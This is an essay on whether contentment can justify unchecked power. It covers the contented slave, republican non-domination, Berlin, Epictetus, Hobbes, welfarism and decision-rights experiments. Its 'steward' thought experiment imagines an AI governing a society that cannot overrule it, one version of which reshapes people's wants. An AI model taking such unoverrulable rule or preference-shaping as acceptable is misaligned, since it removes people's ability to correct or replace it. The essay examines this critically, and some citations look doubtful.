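# The Contented Slave: Whether Satisfaction Can Vindicate Unchecked Power

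## The contented slave and the questions it raises

The contented slave is a stock figure in political philosophy. His kind master feeds him well and lets him do more or less as he likes, and he approves of his life, but the master still owns him. Philosophers use the figure to test theories of freedom, because he has a good deal of freedom if it means that nobody gets in one's way, but none if it means having no master. The same puzzle arises wherever people are pleased with someone who holds power over them and whom they cannot remove. Writers have raised it about husbands, employers, kings and parliaments, and it now comes up for AI systems that might one day run a society's affairs well, with nobody able to overrule them.

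### The kindly master

The figure of the contented slave comes from Rome. Near the beginning of the *Digest*, a compilation of Roman law, the jurists divide all people into free and slave, and define slavery as an institution that puts one person, contrary to nature, under the dominion of another. In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, the historian Quentin Skinner (2002) explains that a free citizen was *sui iuris*, able to act in his own right, while a slave was *sub potestate*, in someone else's power. Neither term depends on how the master behaves. Cicero concluded in the *Philippics*, his speeches against Mark Antony, in 43 BC that even when a master is not oppressive, it is wretched that he could be if he chose.

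The jurists also defined freedom, in terms that are hard to reconcile with their definition of slavery. They wrote that freedom is the natural ability to do whatever one wishes, unless force or law prevents it. In *Two notions of liberty revisited*, David Graeber recounts that medieval commentators immediately saw the problem with this definition. It makes everyone free, since even a slave can do whatever nobody prevents him from doing.

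The character comes from Roman comedy, where the plays of Plautus are full of clever slaves who outwit dim masters and get their way. Skinner and the political theorist Maurizio Viroli took up these slaves, and Dahl and Nexö (2014), in *To Be Unfree*, summarise the lesson they drew, which is that the clever slave is free if freedom means the absence of interference but not if it means the absence of domination. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, is the central figure in the modern revival of republicanism, the tradition of thought about freedom that runs from the Roman Republic through seventeenth-century England to the American Revolution. In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, he and Mounk discuss the same image, with a master so gentle and gullible that the slave can do almost anything he wants. Pettit also gives a domestic example, which Prospect's interviewer retells.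 Nora, in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, has a husband who denies her nothing and never interferes with her choices, though he has immense power over her.

Real slavery was much uglier than this. The historian Keith Bradley, in *The Bitter Chain of Slavery*, describes a late Roman society in which owners expected unquestioning obedience from slaves, including sexual obedience. The idea of the happy slave also suited owners. According to a 2001 review of Kathleen McCarthy's *Slaves, Masters and the Art of Authority in Plautine Comedy*, she reads the loyal slave on the Roman stage as a comforting fantasy for slave-owners in the audience, who could enjoy the thought of domination without effort. The philosophers' contented slave is therefore a stipulation. They assume that the master has every virtue and the slave every comfort, to see what objections remain.

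Seventeenth-century English writers moved the image from the household to the nation. Charles I claimed discretionary powers to imprison without trial and to raise money without Parliament's consent. His critics complained of the actual imprisonments and levies, but Skinner shows that many also complained that if the king could take away their liberties whenever he judged it necessary, they held those liberties "of grace" and not by right. The pamphleteer Henry Parker asked in 1640 how people who could only presume well of their prince differed from bondslaves. American colonists had a similar grievance in the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax they hated, but declared in an associated act that it had the right to impose such taxes as it wished. Pettit compares Parliament to a kindly boss who makes clear that he is still in charge.

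### Four questions

People who argue about the contented slave often argue about different things. At least four questions are in play:

- Is he free?
- Is he well off?
- Does his contentment show that the master is good?
- Does his contentment justify the master's power?

Whether a person is free and whether their life is going well are separate questions, and the answers can differ. Isaiah Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, allowed that an Egyptian peasant needs clothes or medicine before, and more than, personal liberty, and that a person might rightly give up some freedom to relieve other people's misery. He insisted only that such a person has less freedom afterwards, even if the sacrifice is worthwhile. On that view, a slave could live better than a hungry free labourer and still be a slave. Cicero's remark, by contrast, combines the two questions. He calls the slave's condition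 wretched, which is a judgement about how the slave's life is going, and his reason is the master's power, which is a fact about who controls whom. He may be right about both, but he needs a separate argument for each.

A slave's contentment is uncertain evidence that his master is good, because he may also be content if he has never seen another life, or if his master keeps him happy so that he works harder. The last motive is an old one. Bradley reports that Salvian, a Christian critic of Roman slave-owners, recommended kindness as a useful alternative to physical force. To the slave, this kindness and sincere kindness may feel the same for years.

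Whether the master's power is justified is a separate question, since he could be undoubtedly good and still lack the right to rule. The slave's contentment does not show that he consents to that power, because he can approve of how his life is going while disliking the arrangement he lives under or having no view of it. Even real consent may not be enough. Pettit says that in the republican tradition a signed contract does not excuse a relationship in which one party dominates the other, whereas people who think of freedom as non-interference tend to treat the signature as decisive.

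### The terms, in one office

An ordinary job can illustrate the main terms. Suppose a woman works for a firm where the law lets employers dismiss staff without giving a reason. The town will soon hold a meeting about a new road, which her boss supports. He could fire her for speaking against it, but he never would, because he likes her and enjoys an argument. She likes the job and is happy with her life.

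The slave in this example is contented, or satisfied, in the sense that she sincerely approves of how her life is going. This excludes an employee who praises her boss because she is afraid of him, and a slave who smiles to avoid a beating. Such people are common, but their case is easy, since nobody thinks that feigned approval vindicates the power that forced it.

Frustration means being stopped from doing what one actually wants to do. If a worker wants to speak at a meeting and her boss keeps her at work until it is over, he frustrates her.

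Interference covers more than frustration. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, distinguishes three ways of interfering with one of a person's options. The boss can remove the option, as he does by keeping her at work. He can penalize it, which replaces "speak" with a worse option, "speak and lose the bonus". Or he can misrepresent it, such as by telling her that the council has cancelled the meeting. Offering her an extra bonus for staying silent would not be interference if she could turn it down, because the offer adds an option and leaves the old ones in place. Interference does not depend on what she wants. If she has no interest in roads and planned to spend the evening at home, a ban on speaking does not frustrate her, but the boss has still closed one of her options. Berlin's adaptation argument, that people cannot become free by ceasing to want what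 is blocked, relies on this difference between frustration and interference.

The actual boss neither frustrates her nor interferes with her. On the republican account, she still lives under domination because she is subject to another agent's power to interfere at will, whether or not that agent uses it. Republicans call the freedom she lacks non-domination, which means that no one has such power over one's basic choices. Pettit compares her position to facing a row of open doors with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them. She goes through the door she likes, but only because the doorkeeper lets her, which Pettit calls standby control. His ingratiation argument, that nobody becomes free by winning a master's favour, builds on this idea.

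| The boss's conduct | Frustration | Interference | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her from the meeting; she wanted to speak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps her from the meeting; she had no wish to speak | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves her alone, but could fire her for speaking | No | No | Yes |
| Leaves her alone, and a law she can enforce protects her | No | No | No |

Domination comes in degrees. In Pettit's account, it varies with how easily the powerful party could interfere, by what means, and what it would lose by doing so. He told Mounk that a boss's domination is neither as wide nor as deep as a slave-owner's. Pettit and Skinner differ on how domination relates to what a person feels or knows. For Pettit, a person who is merely too timid to enjoy her freedom is not dominated, and the test is whether she has good reason for fear or deference. Skinner puts more weight on awareness.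 In his account, dependence on someone's goodwill, together with knowledge of that dependence, restricts people's liberty. The difference matters for a slave so comfortable that he never thinks about his position.

Power over people is unchecked when they have no effective way to overrule, limit or remove it. In the office, a check might be a law against dismissal without cause, a union, or a labour market in which the employee could quickly find an equally good job. Pettit recalls that when he began teaching in America, the power he had over students shocked him, and he told them that an independent examiner would review the case of anyone who felt unfairly treated. The promise was considerate, but it was a check only if the students could hold him to it. If he could withdraw it whenever he liked, they still depended on his kindness.

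### Negative and positive liberty

Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, which concerns how far other people interfere with me, and positive liberty, which concerns who governs me, also runs through the whole debate. The kindly master's slave has considerable negative liberty but little positive liberty. Berlin thought the two logically independent, since a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a wide area of freedom and a democracy could take a great deal of it away. Positive liberty begins in the wish to be one's own master, and Berlin was wary of how rulers had used that wish. A ruler who claims to know what his subjects' "real" selves want can force them to do it and call the result freedom. Non-domination does not fit neatly into either category. Skinner classes it as negative because it consists in the absence of dependence on another's will. Yet, like positive liberty,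 it concerns who holds the power, and a republican will ask about the despot's position before asking how he has behaved.

### The steward example

All four questions also apply to a whole population. In an imagined society, an AI system called the steward governs the important affairs (the courts, hospitals, money supply and police) for the people's benefit. People rate their satisfaction with their lives at 9 out of 10 on average, and nobody inflates their answer out of fear or politeness. The example has three versions.

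1. The steward has shaped people's wants to fit what it provides. Those who once hoped to run their own schools, say, now prefer the steward's schools, because the steward has worked on the preference. No one can overrule it.
2. The steward leaves people's wants alone and grants nearly all of them. No one can overrule it.
3. The steward leaves people's wants alone and grants nearly all of them, and the people can overrule or replace it.

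Frustration is rare in all three, so anyone who thinks of freedom simply as getting what one wants will rate them about equally.

In Version 1, which isolates shaped wants, people really do get what they want and enjoy it, but the steward achieved this by changing what they want. If it lied to them or quietly closed off the alternatives, it also interfered with them. If it only encouraged them patiently from childhood onward, the definition of interference does not clearly apply, and any objection has to rest on where their wants came from.

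That objection doesn't apply to version 2, because the people's wants are their own. But the steward is still like a kindly master, since it means well and nothing checks its power over the society. The people depend on the steward staying as it is, much as the employee depends on her boss, except that she might find another job or vote for a better employment law.

Version 3 keeps the steward's goodwill but lets people overrule its decisions. The steward follows the same policies and the average is still 9, so someone who prefers version 3 to version 2 cannot argue that people are happier in it. They have to explain what people gain from a power they may never use. One possible answer starts from the word "nearly". In both versions the steward sometimes refuses what people want, perhaps for excellent reasons, but only in version 3 can they reverse the refusal.

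## The case that contentment is enough

Many thinkers would say, for different reasons, that the people in version 3 gain nothing worth having from a power they may never use. The Stoics held that freedom is a condition of the mind that no ruler can take away. Thomas Hobbes thought that only an actual obstacle to what a person wills can reduce freedom. Welfarists, who judge arrangements by how well people's lives go, can grant that the contented slave is unfree but question whether he is missing anything.

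### The slave who wants nothing from his master

Epictetus spent his early life as a slave and later taught philosophy at Nicopolis in Greece, around AD 100. His pupil Arrian wrote down his teaching in the *Discourses*. In the first chapter of book 4, which is about freedom, Epictetus begins with an ordinary definition of a free man as someone who lives as he wishes, gets what he desires, and cannot be compelled or hindered by anyone. He then imagines telling a man who has twice been consul that he is a slave. The man protests that he is a senator, a friend of Caesar and the owner of many slaves, and asks who could compel him except Caesar, the lord of all. Epictetus answers that the man has then admitted to having a master, and is a slave in a great household.

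The argument behind the insult is that anyone who can give or withhold what a man wants can hinder him, and is to that extent his master. Other people have this power over his property and office, but also over his health, his children and his life. His judgement and desire remain in his own power, because nobody can make him assent to what seems false to him. A tyrant can threaten him with chains or death, but the threat works only if he minds them. He therefore becomes free by ceasing to desire whatever other people control.

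Epictetus's model of a free man is Diogenes, the Cynic philosopher. When pirates captured Diogenes and sold him, he immediately began telling his buyer how to dress and how to bring up his children. Epictetus thinks legal freedom does much less to make someone free than this independence of mind. He describes a slave who longs for emancipation, gets it, finds that he has nowhere to eat, and starts flattering rich men for his supper. Before long the freed man misses the master who fed and clothed him. Even if he becomes a senator, he has only reached what Epictetus considers the most splendid slavery of all. On this view, a slave who craves nothing can be freer than a master who craves promotion.

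The usual contented slave is not free by Epictetus's standard, so Epictetus does not vindicate the kindly master. He says that the easier life is for a tame lion that men keep shut up and feed, the more slavish its condition. A man who has no complaints at the moment may only be like a slave at the Saturnalia, the Roman festival when slaves could relax and speak freely while the master was away. Epictetus accepts something close to the republican test, since he tells his listeners to call a man unfree if another has the power to hinder and compel him. But his remedy is to remove the desires that let a master control someone, whereas a republican would remove the master's power.

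None of this defends the master. Epictetus thinks human beings are by nature gentle and cooperative, and that a man who chains his slave damages himself. The slave's inner freedom cannot count in the master's favour either, because a Stoic sage would keep it even on the rack. The sage would be free in all three versions of the steward example, and equally free under a steward that tortured him. But if the people in the example rate their lives at 9 because the steward grants nearly everything they want, Epictetus would class them with the lion. His standard is extremely hard to meet, and he said that he had not met it himself because he still cared about keeping his body in one piece.

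### Hobbes and the tennis court

Hobbes required much less of a free man, who does not have to master his desires as long as nothing stops him from acting on them. He developed this view in a long dispute about free will with John Bramhall, an Anglican bishop. Bramhall believed that earlier causes do not necessitate a free agent's will. Hobbes replied that everything, including the will, has causes that necessitate it, and that liberty is the absence of external impediments to motion. In his example, water flows freely down a channel, but the banks take away its liberty to spread sideways. Water also cannot flow uphill, but it lacks the power to do so, not the liberty, because the obstacle is in its own nature.

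Bramhall described a man deciding whether to play tennis, unaware that the door of the court is locked. He thought the man was plainly mistaken to believe he was free to play. Hobbes answered in *The Questions Concerning Liberty, Necessity, and Chance* (1656) that the shut door is no impediment to the man until he has a will to play.

The reply depends on what Hobbes meant by a will. In *Leviathan* (1651) he describes deliberation as a series of alternating appetites and aversions, and the will as the last of these, the one that leads straight to action. While the man is still deciding, he has no will for the door to impede. If he decides to play tennis, the door stops him when he reaches the court, and he then lacks the liberty to play, but if he decides to stay at home, the door never impedes him.

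By this reasoning, a locked gate does not reduce the liberty of a slave who never wants to leave the estate. Hobbes would find a loss of freedom in only one of the four office cases described earlier, the one where the boss keeps the woman from a meeting at which she wants to speak.

The tennis argument is weak on Hobbes's own terms. Elsewhere in the quarrel he says that a man is free to do something if he can do it when he wills to and refrain when he wills to refrain. By that test, the man outside the locked court is not free to play, whatever he wants, because he could not play if he chose to. Berlin attacks the same weakness when he replies that, on the tennis-court view, a person could gain freedom just by giving up a wish.

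But the kindly master does not need the tennis argument, which concerns a locked door, because his slave's doors are open. He needs only the more modest claim that an open door is no less open because someone else holds the key. According to Pettit (2005), in *Liberty and Leviathan*, this part of Hobbes's view lasted. Hobbes persuaded later thinkers that even an unchecked power of interference reduces freedom only when someone exercises it, though they would not have found his own grounds plausible. He also persuaded them that interference takes away freedom in the same way under a republic as under a dictator. His example was the Italian republic of Lucca, which had the word *Libertas* written on its turrets. He wrote that nobody could infer from this that a citizen of Lucca had more liberty than a subject of the sultan in Constantinople.

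If Hobbes is right, an unchecked ruler who leaves people alone takes no freedom from them. That alone does not show that the ruler has a right to rule, which Hobbes argued for separately. He thought that subjects authorise a sovereign by covenant because the alternative is war. On his account, neither the sovereign's authority nor the subjects' duty to obey depends on whether they are content.

### Lives that go well by their own lights

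Jeremy Bentham put the welfare argument bluntly. In his *Panopticon* letters, published in 1791, he proposed buildings in which one inspector could watch every inmate, and he considered using the design for schools. He imagined a critic asking whether such a school would turn out machines in the likeness of men. Bentham replied that the only question was whether the discipline would increase happiness. Call the pupils soldiers, monks or machines, he wrote, "so they were but happy ones, I should not care."

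Bentham, a hedonist, measured how well a life goes by its pleasures and pains. Other welfarists look to what people want. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), held that the ultimate test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences. On either view the contented slave seems to do well, because his days are pleasant and he gets nearly everything he wants. A critic can object that masters die, go bankrupt or change their minds. This is a powerful objection to real slavery, but philosophers stipulate that none of these things happens in their example. A critic who still objects has to name something else that has gone wrong, without appealing to anyone's happiness or to whether anyone gets what they want.

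Some welfarists count contentment only if it meets certain conditions. Harsanyi counted only the preferences a person would have if he knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and was in a fit state to choose. L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), identified well-being with satisfaction with one's life, which is very close to contentment, but he required the satisfaction to be informed and autonomous. He had in mind people whom oppression has taught to expect little. These conditions cast doubt on the contentment in version 1 of the steward example, where the steward has influenced what people want. They cast much less doubt on it in version 2, where people's wants are their own and they know who is in charge.

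The welfarist can also question whether outsiders have standing to judge a contented man's life. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel him, partly because even the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. An outsider who insists that a contented man's life is going badly claims to know better than the man himself, and if the outsider then frees him against his will, he acts rather like a master. This is a good reason not to force a different life on contented people, but a poor reason to leave the master's power alone, because the master is also an outsider to the slave's life and is the one best placed to overrule him. Mill certainly did not think his argument supported the power of masters. He denied that anyone could validly sell himself into slavery, and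 in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) he complained that men wanted wives who were willing slaves.

The best-known challenge to the welfare argument also centres on a wife. In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), the philosopher Thomas Hill begins by observing that something seems wrong with servility, yet if servile people sacrifice only their own interests, the rest of us seem to have "no right to complain." One of his examples is the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. Nobody forces her to do this. She agrees that women are as able as men, but she believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and she is happy and proud to do it well.

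Hill argues that the wife either misunderstands her moral rights or cares too little about them, and his argument does not depend on her being secretly miserable. He reasons from the Kantian view that every person has equal moral standing, so someone who respects morality has to respect her own standing as well as other people's. Hill also holds that a person can waive a right only if she understands that she has it. If the wife agrees to defer because she thinks she counts for less, her agreement does not release her husband from treating her as an equal. Another woman could do all the same things without being servile if she knew her standing and had her own reasons for doing them.

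A welfarist can accept much of this without changing their view. The wife may be making a moral mistake, but people can be wrong about morality and still have good lives, and Hill has not shown that her life would go better if she stopped deferring. If the problem is that she does not know her rights, someone should tell her about them. If she then keeps deferring because she enjoys it, Hill has little left to object to by his own test. The welfarist might add that teaching her self-respect could ruin a happy marriage.

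This answer works as far as welfare goes, but it does not refute Hill, who was writing about moral standing. His objection is limited because it concerns the attitude of the person who defers, and a slave need not have that attitude. He may know that he is his master's equal, think slavery a disgrace, and still enjoy his days and like the man who owns him. He is then not servile, though he still has a master. Hill's objection also applies to a steward whose people have come to think that they do not deserve a say. It does not obviously apply to version 2, where people may think that they deserve a say and not miss having one. They could even knowingly choose such a life, though they would decide little of importance in it. For the welfarist, whether that is a loss depends on whether people want to decide things, apart from what deciding gets them.

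### What people pay to decide for themselves

Economists have tried to measure that want. It is hard to isolate because the person who makes a decision usually gets more of what she likes, so she may refuse to hand it over only because she expects a worse result. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, devised an experiment to separate the desire to decide from the desire for a better result.

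One participant, the principal, holds the right to make a decision and can delegate it to another, the agent. Whoever makes the decision chooses between two projects and picks an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. That person also pays for the effort. The principal sets the lowest effort from the agent at which she is willing to delegate, and the decision passes to the agent if the agent's effort reaches that minimum.

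In one of the ten games, a principal who keeps the decision earns the most on average, 116 points after costs, by making an effort of 40. She can also expect 116 points if she hands the decision to an agent who makes the same effort. A principal who cared only about her average earnings would therefore set her floor at 40. If she sets it at 60, she turns down every handover worth less than 124 points, and so may give up almost 8 points, or 7 percent, to stay in charge.

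That calculation ignores people's attitudes to risk, so the experiment has another part. The principal now sees two plain lotteries and states the smallest sure payment she would take instead of each. One lottery has the payoffs and odds that she faced when she kept the decision. The other has those of the worst handover that her floor allowed. Nobody delegates anything at this stage. If she had cared only about results when she set the floor, she should now price the two lotteries equally. The premium on control is the gap between the prices:

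premium = (price of the handover lottery − price of the keep-control lottery) ÷ price of the keep-control lottery

The average premium was 16.7 percent, which would mean a floor of about 88 in the game above. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in Cologne with the original instructions and found nearly the same premium, 17.0 percent, among 60 individual principals. They also tested 30 teams of two, whose average premium was similar. But the premium was only 8.6 percent in the 21 teams where neither member felt excluded or gave up on the discussion, compared with 38.7 percent in the other nine. Perhaps people care less about holding on to decisions when they are at ease with how decisions get made. Nine teams is a small sample, though, and Buffat and colleagues (2023) call this part of the analysis exploratory in the published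 version.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), put the question more directly. Each participant made a series of choices between two gambles while a computer adjusted one prize until she liked both gambles equally. Choosing between those two herself could not get her anything better. The researchers then varied the price of choosing to see when she would rather let an anonymous stranger choose for her. Of 1,422 people, 53.8 percent would pay to choose, 19.1 percent would pay nothing either way, and 27.1 percent would pay to avoid choosing. On average people gave up less than seven pence, or 5.0 percent of what the gamble was worth.

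These people may not have been paying to escape another person's control. When a coin toss replaced the stranger, the average payment fell by half, so part of it must have had another source. Freundt and colleagues cannot tell whether that part reflects a liking for choice or a dislike of leaving things to chance. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), tested three possible motives in France and Japan: independence from others, power, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect, whereas a republican would have hoped to find one for independence. People might feel differently about an AI steward than about either a stranger or a coin toss.

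Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (2025), found that the taste for choosing was widespread in nine countries but much stronger in some than in others. They also found tentative evidence linking it to power distance, a measure of how far a society accepts inequalities of power. In *Freedom counts* (2025), a survey of 4,902 people in ten countries, respondents compared sets of options as onlookers, and an overwhelming majority placed some value on freedom for its own sake. This is evidence that people who aren't philosophers also care about options they don't use, although a person can have more options and still have a master.

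These results weaken one argument for the steward in version 2. The steward's defenders cannot assume that people lose nothing as long as the results are equally good, because many people would give something up to decide for themselves. A welfarist can accommodate this by counting control among the things people like. If the steward's people rate their lives at 9 even though they would prefer more say, other good things have made up for the lack of it. Morgan Luck goes further and argues that domination by a friendly superintelligent AI might not be so bad.

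The experiments cannot settle whether people who no longer want control have lost anything. They measure the wish for control by what people will give up for it, and someone without the wish gives up nothing. That result fits both Bentham's view that she is missing nothing and Hill's view that she has stopped valuing something she is owed. The participants also never lived under a power they could not revoke. They decided whether to delegate and on what terms, and the arrangement ended with the experiment. No one followed them through twenty years of being governed well by someone else to see whether the premium they placed on control shrank. If it did, the steward's people would report less unmet desire than before, just as they would if the steward had given them more decisions to make.

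## Berlin's argument that giving up a wish does not make anyone free

People can have fewer unmet wishes because someone has removed the obstacles in their way, or because they have given up some of those wishes. Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, argued that only removing the obstacles makes them freer. He made the argument in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture as a professor of political theory at Oxford. The third part, "The Retreat to the Inner Citadel", is about people who look for freedom by giving up their wishes.

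### The inner citadel

Berlin starts with a man whose aims are blocked by the laws of nature, accidents, other people, or institutions that nobody designed to stop him. Seeing himself as a king who must shorten a frontier too long to defend, the man resolves to want only what he can be sure of getting. As Epictetus taught, a tyrant then cannot control him by threatening his property, his liberty or the people he loves, though in Berlin's telling the man must first kill his natural affections. He has retreated into an inner citadel, his reason or his soul, which neither blind force nor malice can reach.

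Berlin compares giving up a wish to amputating a wounded leg. The patient can end the pain by healing the wound or, if that is too difficult, by cutting off the leg and training himself to want nothing that requires it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Stoic, because the patient loses a leg he might have used, whereas someone who gives up a wish that a tyrant has already blocked loses no further option. He does lose any reason to try again in case the tyrant has relented.

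Berlin attributes this strategy to ascetics, Stoics and Buddhist sages, and sees something of it in countries that pursue economic self-sufficiency. Spisiak (2023), in *Isaiah Berlin’s Liberal Humanism*, calls it renunciation and contrasts it with choice, which Spisiak takes to be the essence of liberty for Berlin. However, Carter and Huseynli (2026), in *Notes to Positive and Negative Liberty*, point out that when Berlin mentions Epictetus, St Ambrose and Kant together in the lecture, he is thinking more of the wise person's independence than of extinguishing desire.

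Kant thought that people could keep their desires and still be free, but that they had to resist and control them. On his view, a person is free when he obeys a law that his own reason has prescribed, and dependent when anything else moves him, including his own appetites. Berlin thinks the Stoic is not far from this, since both place freedom in a self that the outside world cannot affect. Berlin takes the experience behind the doctrine seriously. Plato reports Sophocles as saying that old age had liberated him from love, a cruel master, and Berlin considers that experience as real as liberation from a human slave-owner.

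Berlin also suggests why the doctrine spreads. People who can do little in the world are tempted to withdraw into themselves. He connects Greek Stoicism with the fall of the independent democracies to Macedonian autocracy, Roman Stoicism with the end of the Republic, and a similar inward turn in the German states with the aftermath of the Thirty Years War. Three cases picked to fit the pattern cannot establish it, and people might also learn something true about freedom in harsh times. But people who adopt the doctrine under a tyrant have a strong motive for believing it. Berlin calls it a sublime form of sour grapes, after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are not worth having.

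### The 1969 correction

Berlin's 1958 lecture contained a mistake that undermined this argument. He first described negative liberty as the area in which a man can do what he wants, and said that other people make him unfree by preventing him from doing so. By that definition, the retreat to the citadel succeeds, because nobody prevents a prisoner from doing what he wants if he wants nothing outside his cell. Later in the lecture, Berlin rejected the definition, which he attributed to Mill. If freedom were the ability to do what one wishes, he argued, a tyrant could liberate his subjects by conditioning them to lose their original wishes and embrace the life he had invented for them. They might feel free, but he would have created "the very antithesis of political freedom."

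A reviewer in the *Times Literary Supplement* noticed the inconsistency. When Berlin republished the lecture in *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), he changed the opening to define people as unfree when others prevent them from doing what they could otherwise do. In the book's introduction, he admitted that he had criticised the desire-based definition without realising that he had started from it. If freedom were a matter of satisfying desires, he wrote, he could increase freedom as effectively by eliminating desires as by satisfying them.

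In the introduction, Berlin defines freedom by the doors open to a man instead of by his satisfied desires. His freedom depends on how many doors are open, how far open they are, and how important they are in his life. A man who would rather sit still and vegetate than walk through any of them is no less free. Berlin's example of the other kind of freedom is Posidonius, a Stoic who, while dying of a painful disease, challenged the pain to make him hate it. Berlin admired this but denied that it was the freedom a person loses on going to prison.

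Berlin's account of freedom as open doors handles the case of the tennis player outside Hobbes's locked court, who faces one closed door whether or not he wants to play. But Berlin also weighs doors by their importance in a person's life, which creates a new difficulty. Some weighting of this kind is necessary, as Charles Taylor showed in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979) by comparing Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had few traffic lights. Traffic lights probably stopped a Londoner more often than the ban on worship stopped an Albanian, yet it would be perverse to conclude that Albania was the freer country, because religion matters more than crossing a junction quickly. But if religion matters more because people care more about it, then a person can reduce the loss from a closed door by ceasing to care about it, and Berlin's measure of freedom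 again depends on desire.

Berlin never fully settled whether the extent of a person's freedom depends on his desires. In the abstract of *Freedom and Desire* (1985) on PhilArchive, the philosopher Richard Arneson describes an "intelligent vacillation" in Berlin on this question. The corrected 1969 lecture still contains traces of the old view, since Berlin identifies oppression there by the part other people play "in frustrating my wishes", the language he had meant to remove.

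The damage to Berlin's argument is limited, because an option's importance affects only how much its loss counts. By this measure, a prisoner who loses interest in the outside world may have lost a less important freedom, but he still cannot leave.

### Six steps and a prisoner

In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), Pettit reconstructed Berlin's reasoning as a six-step argument. Suppose a man wants to live at home (option A), but a jailer keeps him in prison (option B).

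1. Assume that a person is free in a choice between A and B as long as nobody interferes with the option he actually prefers.
2. The prisoner prefers A, and the jailer blocks A, so he is unfree.
3. If he preferred B, he would be free.
4. He could therefore make himself free by coming to like prison, without any change in what the jailer does.
5. That is absurd, because nobody becomes free by adapting to a constraint.
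6. The assumption in step 1 must therefore be false.

This is the clearest form of the adaptation argument. Steps 2 to 4 only work out what step 1 implies, so the argument depends on step 5, which some people reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) notes that theorists of positive freedom may accept that people become freer by desiring less, which implies that the contented slave is free after all. For them, step 5 assumes what Berlin needs to prove.

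An argument also supports Berlin's intuition. Suppose the prisoner comes to like his cell in March and wants to go home again in April. On the desire-based view, he was free for a month and then lost his freedom, even though the jailer did nothing new and the cell stayed locked throughout. A friend who lent him a good novel about the sea might also make him less free, by making him want to leave. These results are strange if freedom concerns what other people do to us, but they may not seem strange to someone who thinks of freedom as peace of mind.

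A more serious difficulty is that losing a desire sometimes does seem to free people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver who can turn whichever way she likes but races to a tobacconist because she craves a cigarette, even though she will probably miss a train to an appointment she cares about. If the craving went away, we would naturally say she was free of it. But the craving was itself the obstacle, because it kept her from the appointment, and nobody had blocked her way to the shop. If a town had banned tobacco, losing the craving would relieve her of an addiction but still leave her unfree to buy cigarettes. Step 5 is plausible when applied to options that someone else has closed, but false as a claim that no change of desire ever frees anyone.

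A prisoner's change of heart can be sincere. He might take up a religious life and stay even if the gate were open. John Locke discussed a similar case in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to talk to, and locks the door. The man wakes up and gladly stays. Locke concluded that he stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave. The religious prisoner can likewise be living as he thinks best, and for good reasons, without being free to go. His sincerity may make the locked gate matter less to him, and perhaps it should matter less to us, which the adaptation argument does not deny.

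Step 6 rejects the view that only the preferred option matters, but it does not settle which other options do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defenders of negative liberty usually define it as not being prevented from doing whatever one might desire to do. This definition covers options the prisoner has stopped wanting and many he has never considered. Berlin reached much the same position with his doors. He also treated freedom as a matter of degree, so one locked door among twenty reduces a person's freedom without ending it.

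### What a loss of freedom can buy

Berlin did not think it was a mistake to want less. A prisoner who accepts his cell may well be wiser than one who keeps beating on the door. In the 1969 introduction, Berlin says that a man who learns to want only what he can get may become happier or more secure. In the lecture, he also says that self-denial can be a source of integrity, serenity and spiritual strength.

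Losing freedom can also be worthwhile, as it may be for someone who gives some up to relieve other people's misery. In a 1962 television interview, Berlin accepted two reasons for controlling people: people need other goods, such as security and peace, and one person's freedom can destroy another's. But he added that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom."

What the security is called matters, even though people have the same security under either name. A ruler who calls it a higher kind of freedom does not have to admit that he has taken anything away. If he admits the loss, his subjects can ask whether he took more than he needed and whether they can have some of it back. The welfarist can agree that freedom has been lost, because Berlin's argument does not show, and was not meant to show, that the contented prisoner is badly off.

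### Human material

Berlin's objection to making people content rests on more than the number of options open to them. He takes from Kant the idea that people are authors of their own values, and that a ruler who manipulates them toward goals only he can see treats them as human material for his own design. He quotes Kant as saying that nobody may compel him to be happy in someone else's way. Berlin's targets include Bentham, who judged his proposed school only by its pupils' happiness. In Berlin's view, deceiving people for their own benefit degrades them even if it works, because it treats their purposes as less important than the deceiver's.

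This rests on the premise that all values come from the free choices of individuals, so no value stands above the individual that could justify a ruler in overriding him. A welfarist will reject the premise, because if happiness is good whether or not anyone has chosen it, it can be weighed against the individual's will. Berlin introduces the premise conditionally, as something Kant held, though he plainly sympathizes with it. People who are unsure about Kant's theory of value may still dislike the idea of someone engineering their contentment, especially if they imagine finding out about it.

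It is also hard to say what counts as moulding. Berlin objects to shaping people "against their will", but parents and teachers shape children before they have much of a will about such things, and everyone's wants come from somewhere. John Christman, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, offers a test based on how people form their desires, whatever those desires are for. His example is a Muslim woman who follows the fundamentalist doctrines of her family. She is unfree, in the positive sense, if indoctrination or deceit produced her wish to conform, but free if she knew of other reasonable ways to live, could really have chosen them, and weighed them rationally. The test lets us object to indoctrination without objecting to upbringing in general, although few people have weighed their whole way of life like this.

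### The "real" self

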